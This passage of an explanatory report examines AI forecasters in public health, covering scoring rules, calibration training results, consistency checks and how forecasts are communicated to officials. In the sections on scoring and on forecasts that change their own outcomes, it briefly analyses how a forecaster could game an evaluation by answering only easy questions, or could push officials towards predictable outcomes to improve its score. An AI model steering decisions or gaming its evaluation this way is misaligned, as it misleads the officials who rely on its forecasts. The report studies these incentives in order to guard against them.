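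Making a human responsible for a decision does not guarantee a better one. An official who replaces an AI's forecast of 30% with 10% on instinct has also made a forecast, and the department should record and score it like any other. If the official has information the AI lacked, such as a new report of an outbreak in a nursing home, the department can check over time whether corrections of this kind improve the forecasts. An official may also accept the forecast but decline to act because the burden would fall unfairly on one group. The department should record that as a disagreement about values, so that nobody later mistakes it for a forecasting error.

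### Probabilities for one-off events

Some decisions concern events without precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A probability can rest on the frequency of similar past events, on a well-tested theory or on the judgement of a forecaster with a good record. They argue that there are no past events similar to extinction from AI and no adequate theory of it. They also argue that a good record of predicting elections does not make a forecaster believable about extinction from AI, just as it would not make the same forecaster believable about aliens landing.

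Estimates of this risk vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government has to justify burdensome restrictions to people who reasonably disagree, and that it cannot do so with an unexplained number.

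They also argue that a track record could not show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. These figures are too high because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. Nobody could collect that many questions about pandemics or extinction, so their conclusion still holds for those risks.

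The main reply is that refusing to state a number does not remove the uncertainty. Suppose a new virus appears in farm workers, and a government could spend $50 million on vaccine doses that would avoid a $10 billion loss if the virus spread widely. The doses are worth buying if the chance of wide spread is above 0.5%. A government that declines because nobody can estimate the risk is acting as if it were below 0.5%. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly objects that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if the risk from AI is unknowable, they can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks that these policies also help if the risk is high.

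The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that a unique event can in principle be given a probability. A government also doesn't need an exact figure. If every defensible estimate for the farm virus lies between 1% and 20%, it should buy the vaccine, because the whole range is above the 0.5% threshold. If the estimates run from 0.01% to 5%, they fall on both sides of the threshold, so the government has to consider other factors, such as whether the doses would be useful against related viruses.

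The cost-loss rule is least helpful when the possible loss is almost unlimited. The threshold then falls towards zero, so almost any probability would justify almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. The decision then depends entirely on an estimate that nobody can test, which is a strong reason not to base the policy on it.

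An AI forecaster will readily give a figure such as 2.3% for the farm virus. If it has no track record on similar outbreaks, the decimal place adds no information, and officials should decide how much weight to give the figure based only on the evidence and reasoning they can check.

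## What should AI forecasters be trained to do when they state a probability?

Recalibration needs a record of past errors, and a department facing a new disease or a newly released AI model may not have one. It then has to rely on how the developer trained the model. Training pushes an AI system towards whatever output scores best, so a developer who wants honest probabilities has to choose a score that rewards them. (For an AI, "honest" means here only that the stated probability is the system's best estimate.)

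### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score penalises a forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability, p, and an outcome of 1 or 0. If the true chance is q, the penalty is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² otherwise:

expected penalty = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= q − 2qp + p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q. If the chance of overflow is 30%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 30%, 0.25 for a forecast of 10% and 0.30 for a forecast of 0%. In practice nobody knows the true chance, but the same algebra applies to the forecaster's best estimate of it.

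Other scores that look reasonable lack this property. Suppose the developer gives one point whenever the forecaster names the outcome that occurs. At a 30% chance of overflow, the best answer is "no overflow", which earns 0.7 points on average whether the forecaster is 51% or 99% confident. Penalising the gap between p and the outcome is worse. The expected penalty is q + (1 − 2q)p, which at q = 0.3 is lowest when p is zero. A forecaster trained this way would learn to state 0% for any event with a chance below 50% and 100% for any event with a chance above 50%.

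### Training language models to be calibrated

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then train it further to be useful, a stage called post-training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that before post-training, GPT-4's confidence in its answers to exam questions closely matched how often it was right, but that the match was much worse afterwards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found the same pattern, and attributes it to rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right. Such rewards give a lucky guess the same score as a confident correct answer, and an admission of ignorance the same score as a wrong answer.

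They tested a remedy on a model with seven billion parameters. The model answered a question, stated its confidence and received this reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's actual chance of being right. The reward needs the first term because a model trained on the Brier penalty alone could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

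Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They first removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many questions were hard or impossible to answer. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other tasks |
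|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task. On unfamiliar tasks the error was still 21 percentage points, which would be far too large for deciding whether to open a ward. Prompting was no substitute for training. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

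Real events are harder to learn from than these questions, which already had answers, because even a good forecast of 10% looks bad one time in ten. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and another 100,000 generated by software. The reward was the negative Brier score. The model was trained on each question once, in date order, with news headlines from before the forecast date. All 1,265 test questions came after the last training question had resolved.

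| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Market prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model did better than o1, which was a leading model at the time and probably at least ten times larger, but the market still did much better. Combining seven forecasts explains little of the improvement in calibration. Single forecasts from a version trained on only the first 10,000 questions already had a calibration error of 0.067.

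In one variant, the model became badly overconfident even though it was trained on the Brier score, which is proper. It put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. The training algorithm caused this by generating several forecasts for each question, comparing their scores and dividing the differences by their spread. Suppose the true chance is 90% and the model generates forecasts of 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores better by 0.01 when the event happens and worse by 0.19 when it doesn't. Over ten typical questions, it gains 0.09 and loses 0.19, so the 90% forecast scores better overall. Dividing by the spread makes every gain and loss the same size, so training favors the 100% forecast, which scores better on nine of the ten questions. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. A supplier's statement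 that it trained a model on a proper score is therefore not enough without a calibration test of the finished model.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) extended this training to models that look for their own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, they trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and let it search for information from before each question's cut-off date. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and it made fewer searches per question (2.25 instead of 3.8). It also finished ahead of four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5. But its Brier score was 0.254, and if Afifi and colleagues calculated this as Turtel and colleagues did, answering 50% to every question would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. The ranking is better evidence of how hard the questions were than of how useful the forecasts would be.

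Training may improve a model's stated probabilities more than its factual accuracy. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, reinforcement learning improved the numerical calibration score by 0.31 to 0.38, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed by only 1.3 points. The comparison is rough because the two scales differ. Still, a department should expect such training to improve an AI's calibration, so that events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, before it improves the AI's predictions of pandemic waves.

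Some developers reward the quality of the reasoning instead of the outcome, according to *FutureWorld* (2026), a paper on training with live questions. This gives faster feedback, but a grader may prefer a persuasive argument to an accurate forecast. Live questions prevent the model from finding the answers online. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) used questions that were written before training and resolved afterwards, typically three to seven days after the forecast date. They were drawn from sources on finance, politics, sport, technology and entertainment. Neither paper shows that a model will be calibrated about hospital admissions three weeks ahead, and calibration carried over only partly to new tasks in the experiment by Damani and colleagues. Developers could write epidemic questions from the forecast hubs' archives, but the model would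 learn about only a few waves, even from thousands of questions.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome

Some errors can be seen immediately. If an AI gives a 60% chance that admissions will exceed 200 and a 50% chance that they won't, at least one figure is wrong. Someone could sell a $1 bet on the first outcome for 60 cents and a $1 bet on the second for 50 cents, collecting $1.10 and paying out only $1 whatever happened.

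*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test with ten logical rules. One rule is that the chance of a wave, multiplied by the chance of overflow if there is a wave, must equal the chance of both. If an AI gives 40% and 50% for the first two, it has to give 20% for the third. The researchers measure each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. On their scale, stating 50% and 60% for two opposite outcomes scores about 0.01. Stating 1% and 89% also misses a total of 100% by ten points but scores about 0.06, because a small error in a very low probability can be a large error in the odds.

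Among the language models that Paleka and colleagues tested, those with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including the one about conditional probabilities, but consistency on others was a poor guide to accuracy. Adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions did not make them more accurate, and it made them more consistent only on the rules used for the adjustment. Forecasts can also be perfectly consistent and wrong, as they would be if someone calculated them all from IHME's early bell curve.

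The tests are most useful when policymakers can't wait for the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and an agency could build similar ones for the chance of a new pandemic this decade. A model that fails them shouldn't influence policy on such questions, but passing them doesn't give a model a track record.

### What a good score can miss

Training on outcomes works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a developer has 1,000 independent questions about events that each have a 0.1% chance. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case a model trained on the results would learn to answer 0%. Answering 0% instead of 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by only one millionth of a point, but the difference matters to a government that would buy vaccine at any risk above 0.05%.

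The logarithmic score gives an unlimited penalty to a forecaster that assigns 0% to an event that then happens, but Damani and colleagues show that adding this score to a reward for correct answers can end up rewarding wrong answers. A more practical approach is to train forecasters on the steps that lead to a disaster. If one outbreak in ten reaches 100 cases, one in ten of those reaches 1,000, and one in ten of those reaches 10,000, then the chance that an outbreak reaches 10,000 cases is 0.1%. The earlier steps provide many more outcomes to learn from. The last step still provides few, and it may not follow the same pattern.

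An AI's forecasts can also be calibrated on average but not during growth. Suppose an AI gives a 10% chance of overflow in each of 100 weeks. Overflow follows in four of 80 calm weeks and six of 20 growth weeks, so the forecasts are calibrated overall, but the real risk was 5% in the calm weeks and 30% in the growth weeks. Training on calibration error alone would not change these forecasts. Training on the Brier score would reward the AI for learning to distinguish the two kinds of week, since its score would improve from 0.09 to 0.08. That incentive is small, though, and depends on having enough growth weeks in the training data.

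The same example shows why calibration alone rewards vague forecasts, since a model can avoid large misses by always giving the long-run frequency. If evaluators leave unanswered questions out of the average, a model can also improve its score by answering only easy ones. Turtel and colleagues instead gave a missing forecast a penalty of 0.25 in their tests, the same as for an answer of 50%. Honestly reporting a probability of q has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.25, so a model gains nothing by not answering.

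### Forecasts that make themselves true

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the proof fails without this assumption. Suppose hospitals order extra supplies of a drug when they read that a shortage is likely, so that a stated probability p leads to an actual chance of 0.2 + 0.5p:

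| Stated chance of a shortage | Actual chance | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

Only 40% is accurate, but 0% scores best. In this case the false forecast happens to prevent some shortages. If the actual chance were 0.3 + 0.5p, the accurate forecast would be 60%, but 100% would score best. Publishing that forecast would raise the chance of a shortage to 80%. Events with a probability near 50% are the hardest to predict, so a forecaster that can influence an event improves its score by pushing the event towards certainty.

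For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, but these rules penalize an error at some probabilities enormously more than the same error at others. For three or more outcomes, they proved that no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast that close. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities that resulted from it averaged 0.10.

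Changing the training works better than changing the score. The developer can hold the actual chance fixed while adjusting the forecast, then measure the chance again. In the table's example, a forecast that starts at 0% would move to 20%, 30% and 35% before settling at 40%. Training on past questions also removes the incentive, because the AI's forecast can't have influenced the outcome. The danger arises when a developer rewards an AI based on the outcomes of forecasts that governments have read and acted on. An agency should still score those forecasts, but the developer shouldn't simply use the scores as rewards.

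*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes asking for a separate forecast under each possible action. Once the action is fixed, the forecast no longer affects the outcome, but a forecaster could still mislead officials into choosing the action with the most predictable result. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests making forecasters compete, so that each gains only what another loses. Making the outcome easier to predict would then help a forecaster's rival just as much. All these results come from mathematics and simulations, not from AI forecasters that agencies already use, but the incentive to steer officials towards predictable outcomes will grow as more of them follow the same system.

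### Should a forecaster lean towards caution?

Suppose an AI's best estimate of the chance of overflow is 10%, and a mistake could lead to deaths. Some people would want it to report 25% to be safe.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because evidence never proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. That judgment depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to the people who know what is at stake. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%. Jeffrey answered that a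 probability expresses a degree of belief, which someone can hold without accepting any further hypothesis.

Heather Douglas revived Rudner's side of the argument in 2000 by pointing to choices that scientists make before they reach any probability. In studies of whether dioxin caused cancer in rats, experts disagreed about which tissue samples showed tumours. Counting doubtful samples as tumours makes a false alarm more likely but a missed danger less likely. Douglas thinks scientists should consider the consequences when making such choices, but that values should never take the place of evidence. Her position therefore does not justify raising a probability from 10% to 25% on the grounds that overflow would be terrible.

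The case against shading is much stronger when one AI advises many governments. Suppose 50 city health departments use the same AI, and each faces the earlier choice about a surge ward, which is worth opening at any risk above 20%. If the true risk is 10% and the AI shades its forecast to 25%, each city would spend $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 million, wasting $50 million in total in one week. Cities that add their own safety margin will count the same caution twice. No direction of shading is cautious for everyone, because a hospital may use the same forecast to decide whether to postpone cancer operations, and exaggerating the risk could delay treatment those patients need. A local adviser might guess one city's priorities correctly, but an AI can't shade one forecast to suit 50 cities with different priorities.

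Jeffrey is therefore right about the number itself, but Douglas is right that an AI forecaster, or its developer, still makes choices that depend on values. These include what counts as overflow, whether to include doubtful cases, and which of several defensible models to use when they give 5%, 10% and 25%. Some forecasters also have to decide when to send an alert. If an AI that monitors outbreak reports puts a 2% chance on a cluster of pneumonia cases becoming an epidemic, deciding whether to send one involves the judgement that Rudner described. The department can make that judgement itself by setting the alert threshold. Adjusting a forecast for honest doubt about the model's reliability is different from shading it. If the model's intervals have been too narrow in past growth phases, widening them makes the forecast more accurate.

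### What AI developers ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, built around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) also support Jeffrey's division of labour, because OpenAI wants a model to point out consequences that a user has overlooked but not to substitute its own judgement for the user's.

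In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. The company rules out even white lies and discourages deliberate vagueness, so shading a forecast for the user's own good would break its standard. Anthropic also warns that because all copies of a model share the same weights, their mistakes are correlated and add up, as with the 50 cities.

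These principles include no scoring rule or required level of calibration, and they don't cover forecasts that change their own outcomes. General advice about uncertainty can also encourage overconfidence if a developer turns it into a reward carelessly. In the first Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That order is sensible, but if a developer scored the five outcomes as 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, a model that is 60% sure would average 0.4 points by answering confidently and 0.2 by hedging, so it would learn not to express its uncertainty.

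Advice about caution has a similar weakness. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to give information on medical, legal and financial matters without definitive advice. A model could wrongly treat both information, such as a 30% chance of overflow, and advice, such as "open the ward", as too sensitive to give. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI now tests how well its models follow the Spec. Calibration needs its own test, because a model can talk about its uncertainty in every conversation and still be wrong about how uncertain it should be.

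Developers and agencies could agree on more specific norms for forecasts:

- An AI forecaster should report its best estimate and never move it to influence a decision, because users of the same number have different thresholds and different ideas of caution.
- Developers should train on a proper score and then test the finished model, since the training algorithm used by Turtel and colleagues produced false certainty despite a proper score.
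- Suppliers should report calibration separately for epidemics and for weeks of rapid growth. In the tests by Damani and colleagues, the calibration error was seven times as large on unfamiliar tasks.
- Evaluators should choose the questions and count a missing answer as 50%, so that a model can't improve its score by avoiding hard questions.
- Forecasts about distant or rare events should pass consistency checks, but suppliers shouldn't present a pass as evidence of accuracy, because Paleka and colleagues improved consistency without improving accuracy.
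- Developers shouldn't reward a model for outcomes that its own published forecasts may have changed, given the incentive that Oesterheld and colleagues identified.

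## How should an AI forecast be reported to officials and the public?

Even an honest, well-calibrated forecast doesn't help officials who misread it or never see it. *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling* (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018) reports a 2015 survey of 39 US public health practitioners, conducted two years after the CDC began organising flu forecasts, in which 64% knew such forecasts existed. COVID-19 made forecasts famous, but *How does policy modelling work in practice?* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025) describes many of the networks linking scientists to governments as improvised during the crisis.

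### What officials wanted from forecasts

The best evidence on how officials used pandemic forecasts comes from Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*. They surveyed 143 people, covering 46 countries, and interviewed 13. Confidence in a forecast often depended less on how sophisticated its statistics were than on whether officials knew the modellers and thought it fitted local conditions. The table shows how many respondents gave each reason for confidence, by the income level of their country.

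| Reason for confidence | High | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the modellers' earlier work | 76% | 75% | 63% | 62% |
| Direct contact with the modellers | 68% | 92% | 54% | 46% |
| An explicit statement of uncertainty | 72% | 83% | 34% | 23% |

These groups are small (the low-income column represents 13 people). Christen and colleagues also recruited partly through modelling networks, so their respondents probably knew more modellers than most officials do.

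The paper's summary also contains a comparison that does not match its detailed results. According to the summary, 47% of respondents in low- and lower-middle-income countries said that colleagues did not understand the modelling methods, compared with 3% in high-income countries. The detailed results give 32% for low-income countries, 22% for lower-middle-income countries and 15% for high-income countries. The 3% is the share of high-income respondents who said that they themselves did not understand the methods. The gap between richer and poorer countries is therefore much smaller than the summary suggests, and forecasters everywhere should expect some readers not to follow the methods.

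Officials often needed an answer to a yes-or-no question. One told Christen and colleagues that "the issue is more about a binary decision", such as whether to order more tests. In Iceland, decision-makers wanted to know whether things would get twice as bad, half as bad or stay about the same. Respondents received scientific papers more often than they wanted, and graphs and short policy briefs less often than they wanted. A report to a health department should therefore begin with the chance of crossing the threshold that matters, such as the number of admissions its hospitals can handle.

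Some officials in poorer countries resisted models from abroad because outsiders had imposed them without consultation and the models did not fit local data. An AI forecast from a foreign company could meet the same resistance, even if it is accurate. A local epidemiologist who has checked the inputs and can answer questions would help, but officials should not treat that person's reputation as evidence that the AI is accurate. In lower-middle-income countries, 60% of respondents said that a record of past forecasts gave them confidence, and an AI supplier can provide such a record without a personal relationship.

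### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Agencies sometimes leave out the range around a number because they fear it will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the number with a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

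The vague sentence reduced average trust in the number from 4.52 to 3.51. The range reduced it to 4.31, a drop that could have been due to chance. Across four experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the number, but the vague sentence reduced it more than three times as much. The researchers also tested a range in a live *BBC News* article about unemployment. Among 1,531 readers, it had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

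Those numbers described the present or the past, and people might react differently to a forecast. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 2,309 British adults in May 2020 (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Some read that the country could expect about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day in the coming week, and others read an estimate for the week just past. Adding a range again had no significant effect on trust. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number from 4.12 to 3.76 on a seven-point scale, but did not reduce trust in the people who produced it.

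In the same experiment, people who saw the range for the coming week, 371 to 1,081 deaths a day, thought the forecast was no more uncertain than did people who saw only the single figure of 591. Van der Bles and colleagues had similarly found that halving or doubling a range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought a number was. Ranges may preserve trust partly because readers don't know how to interpret them.

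That is a problem if the aim is calibrated trust, because a nearly threefold range *should* make people less confident in the central number. An agency can help by explaining what the range means for the decision. A forecast of 125 to 260 admissions is easier to interpret if the agency adds that hospitals can handle 200, so the top of the range would exceed their capacity by 60 patients.

Some people trust a source less when it gives a range. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants in a group of earlier studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a range around future COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists. All these studies measured what people thought just after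 reading. None measured how much trust was lost when an outcome fell far from a number that an agency had published without a range, and that loss could well be larger.

### Words for probabilities

Words such as "likely" are easier to read than percentages, but people disagree about what they mean. Tetlock's example, "distinct possibility", can mean anything from 20% to 80%. A department that opens its surge ward when the risk of overflow is above 20% could not tell from that phrase whether the risk barely justifies opening the ward or overflow is probable.

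Tetlock thinks experts also have a motive to be vague. At a panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School, he said that well-known forecasters gain little from giving explicit numbers, because they can at best tie and they lose status if they are wrong. An agency that publishes an AI's forecasts also has a reputation to protect, though the AI itself does not.

Some organisations define words such as "likely" with numerical ranges. In US intelligence reports, "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), it means at least 66%. A 60% chance is therefore "likely" in an intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested IPCC wording in 24 countries and found that readers' interpretations were closer to the official meanings when the text gave the numbers beside the words.

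Words like "unlikely" can mislead a decision-maker even when everyone understands the scale. A 30% chance of overflow is "unlikely" on both scales but well above the 20% threshold for opening the ward. An official who reads only "overflow is unlikely" may leave the ward shut. The report should give the percentage and the threshold first, and use words only to supplement them.

### When people follow AI too much or too little

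*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI's incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting its correct advice. These definitions work for a medical diagnosis but not for a probability, which a single outcome can't prove right or wrong. For a forecast, over-reliance means giving it more weight than its record supports, and under-reliance means giving it less.

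Experiments have found that people can trust algorithms too little or too much. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake give its forecasts less weight even though it is more accurate than the human alternative. In other experiments, people without special expertise gave advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than when the same advice came from a person. People can also defer so much to an algorithm that they miss errors they had the information to catch.

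Aversion to algorithms is a particular danger with probabilistic forecasts, because good ones often look wrong. If a calibrated AI gives a 10% chance of overflow in each of ten independent weeks, there is a 65% chance that hospitals will overflow in at least one of them. A department that dropped its forecaster after the first unexpected overflow would soon drop most good forecasters. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* cites research in which people were less averse to an imperfect algorithm when they had a little control over it. A department could have that control by setting the alert threshold itself, which would not change the forecast probability.

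Over-reliance is harder to prevent. The review *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study in which 457 clinicians received advice from a systematically biased AI. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly protect them. A simpler remedy is to warn people that the AI may be wrong, which made them less likely to pick up its bias in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Changing when the AI's advice appeared could reduce over-reliance, but people then ignored more good advice, and their overall performance stayed the same.

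The evidence is mixed on whether showing people an AI's track record helps. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems they had been told or had seen were more accurate. But another face-matching study, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found no advantage in telling people how accurate the AI was. One explanation is that an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which answers are wrong.

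An agency can recalibrate a forecast before publishing it, so that readers don't have to adjust for the model's track record themselves. It should lead with the corrected probability, then give the original figure and the track record so readers can check the correction.

### Fluent explanations

Language models usually answer in confident, well-organised prose, and readers may take the quality of the writing as a sign of accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each of the 301 participants saw a language model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

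The models' internal confidence was a useful guide to their reliability, but their ordinary explanations conveyed little of it to readers. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers of the explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

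Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People did respond to plain statements such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' reliability better. However, their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most knew too little about the subject to find a better answer, even when they suspected that the model was wrong. A health official in the same position needs a second forecast as well as a warning about the first.

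The models in this experiment, such as GPT-3.5, are several generations old, but the effect of length depends on the readers as well as the model. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites later research in which explanations and a humanlike manner also increased people's reliance on AI. It links the models' confident tone partly to training on users' preferences, because users prefer answers that sound certain.

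Officials value conversations with modellers, and a language model can offer one at any hour. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* points out that a long conversation could help people judge an adviser's competence or could just persuade them, and that researchers don't yet know how people adjust their trust over repeated conversations. Until they do, a department should use a short, fixed format for its forecasts. Software should copy the probabilities from the archived forecast so that a language model can't change "30%" to "unlikely" in a summary.

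### Rules for reporting a forecast

Epidemic modellers already have a 19-item checklist for research papers, EPIFORGE 2020. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) describe its development in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. A panel of 46 modellers and users of models rated each proposed item from 1 to 10. Items averaging at least 8 went into the checklist, and the panel discussed the borderline ones at a final meeting. Several of the 19 items would also improve a weekly forecast for officials.

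Under the checklist, forecasters should publish time-stamped versions of their results, which show whether they made a forecast before the outcome and when they updated it. For an AI forecast, the record should also identify the model version, the latest data the model received and, for a language model, the exact instructions. If the British slide of October 2020 had shown the projection's date, viewers would have known that the projection was three weeks old.

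Forecasters should also state specifically what they assume about current and future interventions, for example "if schools reopen on 18 January". They could then use that assumption to excuse an error only if schools stayed closed. With a vague assumption such as "if present trends continue", they could excuse almost any error.

Pollett and colleagues also recommend comparing the forecast with a simple benchmark, describing its weaknesses and explaining its uncertainty in plain language. They wrote these items for research papers, which usually report a model's accuracy over a whole study. A weekly report should instead give the coverage of past forecasts made at the same horizon and in the same phase of the epidemic, and the number of waves they came from.

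EPIFORGE has no rule for withdrawing a forecast, but the CDC's long delay in dropping its case forecasts shows why agencies need one. A city could decide before the season to withdraw its forecasts if at least three of the last eight 95% intervals miss the outcome. If the results are independent, a calibrated forecaster has only about a 0.6% chance of failing this test in any given eight weeks, while a forecaster whose intervals contain only half of outcomes has an 86% chance. Real misses tend to cluster, so false alarms will be more common than this calculation implies.

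The city should apply the test to its one-week forecasts, because three-week forecasts take too long to score. If a forecast fails, the city needs something to publish in its place, since even a failing forecast can do better than assuming no change, as the CDC's case ensemble did. It could publish a simpler forecast with wider intervals and explain why it switched.

### An agency that graded itself

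The CDC publishes an outlook each August for the coming winter, and in 2026 it published a comparison of its last outlook with what had happened. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* gives peak weekly hospital admissions per 100,000 people:

| | 2024–25 peak | 2025–26 peak | Change | What the CDC expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, flu and RSV combined | 19.5 | 16.6 | −15% | Within 20% of the previous peak |
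| COVID-19 | 4.2 | 2.0 | −52% | Within 20%, or higher |
| RSV | 3.9 | 3.0 | −23% | Within 20% |

The CDC acknowledged that the combined forecast was right and that the COVID-19 forecast was badly wrong. It offered several possible reasons for the low COVID-19 peak, including immunity from a large summer wave and less testing in hospitals, but did not use them to excuse the error.

The evaluation applied a looser standard to RSV. It describes the fall as "approximately 20%" and counts the forecast as correct, but the published rates imply a fall of 23%. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because even the most favourable unrounded values would give almost 21%. The error is small, but it shows why an agency should set its grading rules in advance and let someone else apply them.

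The outlook was also hard to test. The CDC wrote that the combined peak would "likely" be within 20% of the previous one but didn't give a probability, so nobody can check whether events it calls "likely" happen as often as it expects. Even if it had, judging calibration from one national outlook a year would take decades. The forecast was also essentially that this winter would be like the last, so its success doesn't show that the CDC's experts improved on a simple baseline. The agency could learn faster by giving a probability for each disease in each region.

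Two measures of COVID-19 admissions diverged in the evaluation. One came from hospitals' reports, and the CDC had inferred the other from emergency department visits. A forecast should therefore name the data it will be judged against. Otherwise the forecasters could later choose whichever measure makes them look better.

### Human oversight

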